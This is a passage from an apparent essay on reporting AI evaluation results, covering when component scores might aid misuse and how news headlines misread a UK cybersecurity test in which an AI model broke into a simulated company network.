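One objection is that detailed results could help people misuse a model, which is a serious concern for component scores. If a report shows that a model reliably completes four steps of an attack but fails at the fifth, an attacker learns which step to do by hand or hire someone to do.

Most of the six facts don't carry this risk. Someone who learns that two scores came from the same runs, or that five tasks had equal weights, is no closer to building a weapon. Developers can also publish counts without revealing methods. In the Linux project, OpenAI published the number of bugs that passed each stage but withheld the technical details of the exploits.

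When the scores are sensitive, STREAM lets a developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. This is worse than publishing the scores, because readers have to trust that body. But it is much better than a vague sentence, which may hide a weakness from attackers but also hides it from everyone else. A developer who withholds component scores can still state which reading of the overall claim is correct.

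### Whether a short summary can carry it

Headlines have little room for detail, but coverage of a British cybersecurity test suggests that length is only part of the problem. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* put the fastest run's time in its headline, and the article explained that the median run took about 15 hours and that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave the time as just over five hours without explaining that this was the fastest run.

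The five-hour figure in the headline is the best of 12 runs, so a reader who expects it from a typical run has confused "at least one run" with "most runs". "In 15 hours" would have fitted just as easily. Engadget's article corrects the misreading in a few short sentences.

A headline can't include every limit on a result. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are two short of the 14 needed to claim a success rate above 80%. All the attempts also took place on one network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the network had no human defenders, and that a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

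These facts belong in the full report, with a table that a journalist can find quickly. In the summary, the words that limit a number to one reading should be in the same sentence as the number, because someone copying the claim could easily leave out the next sentence.
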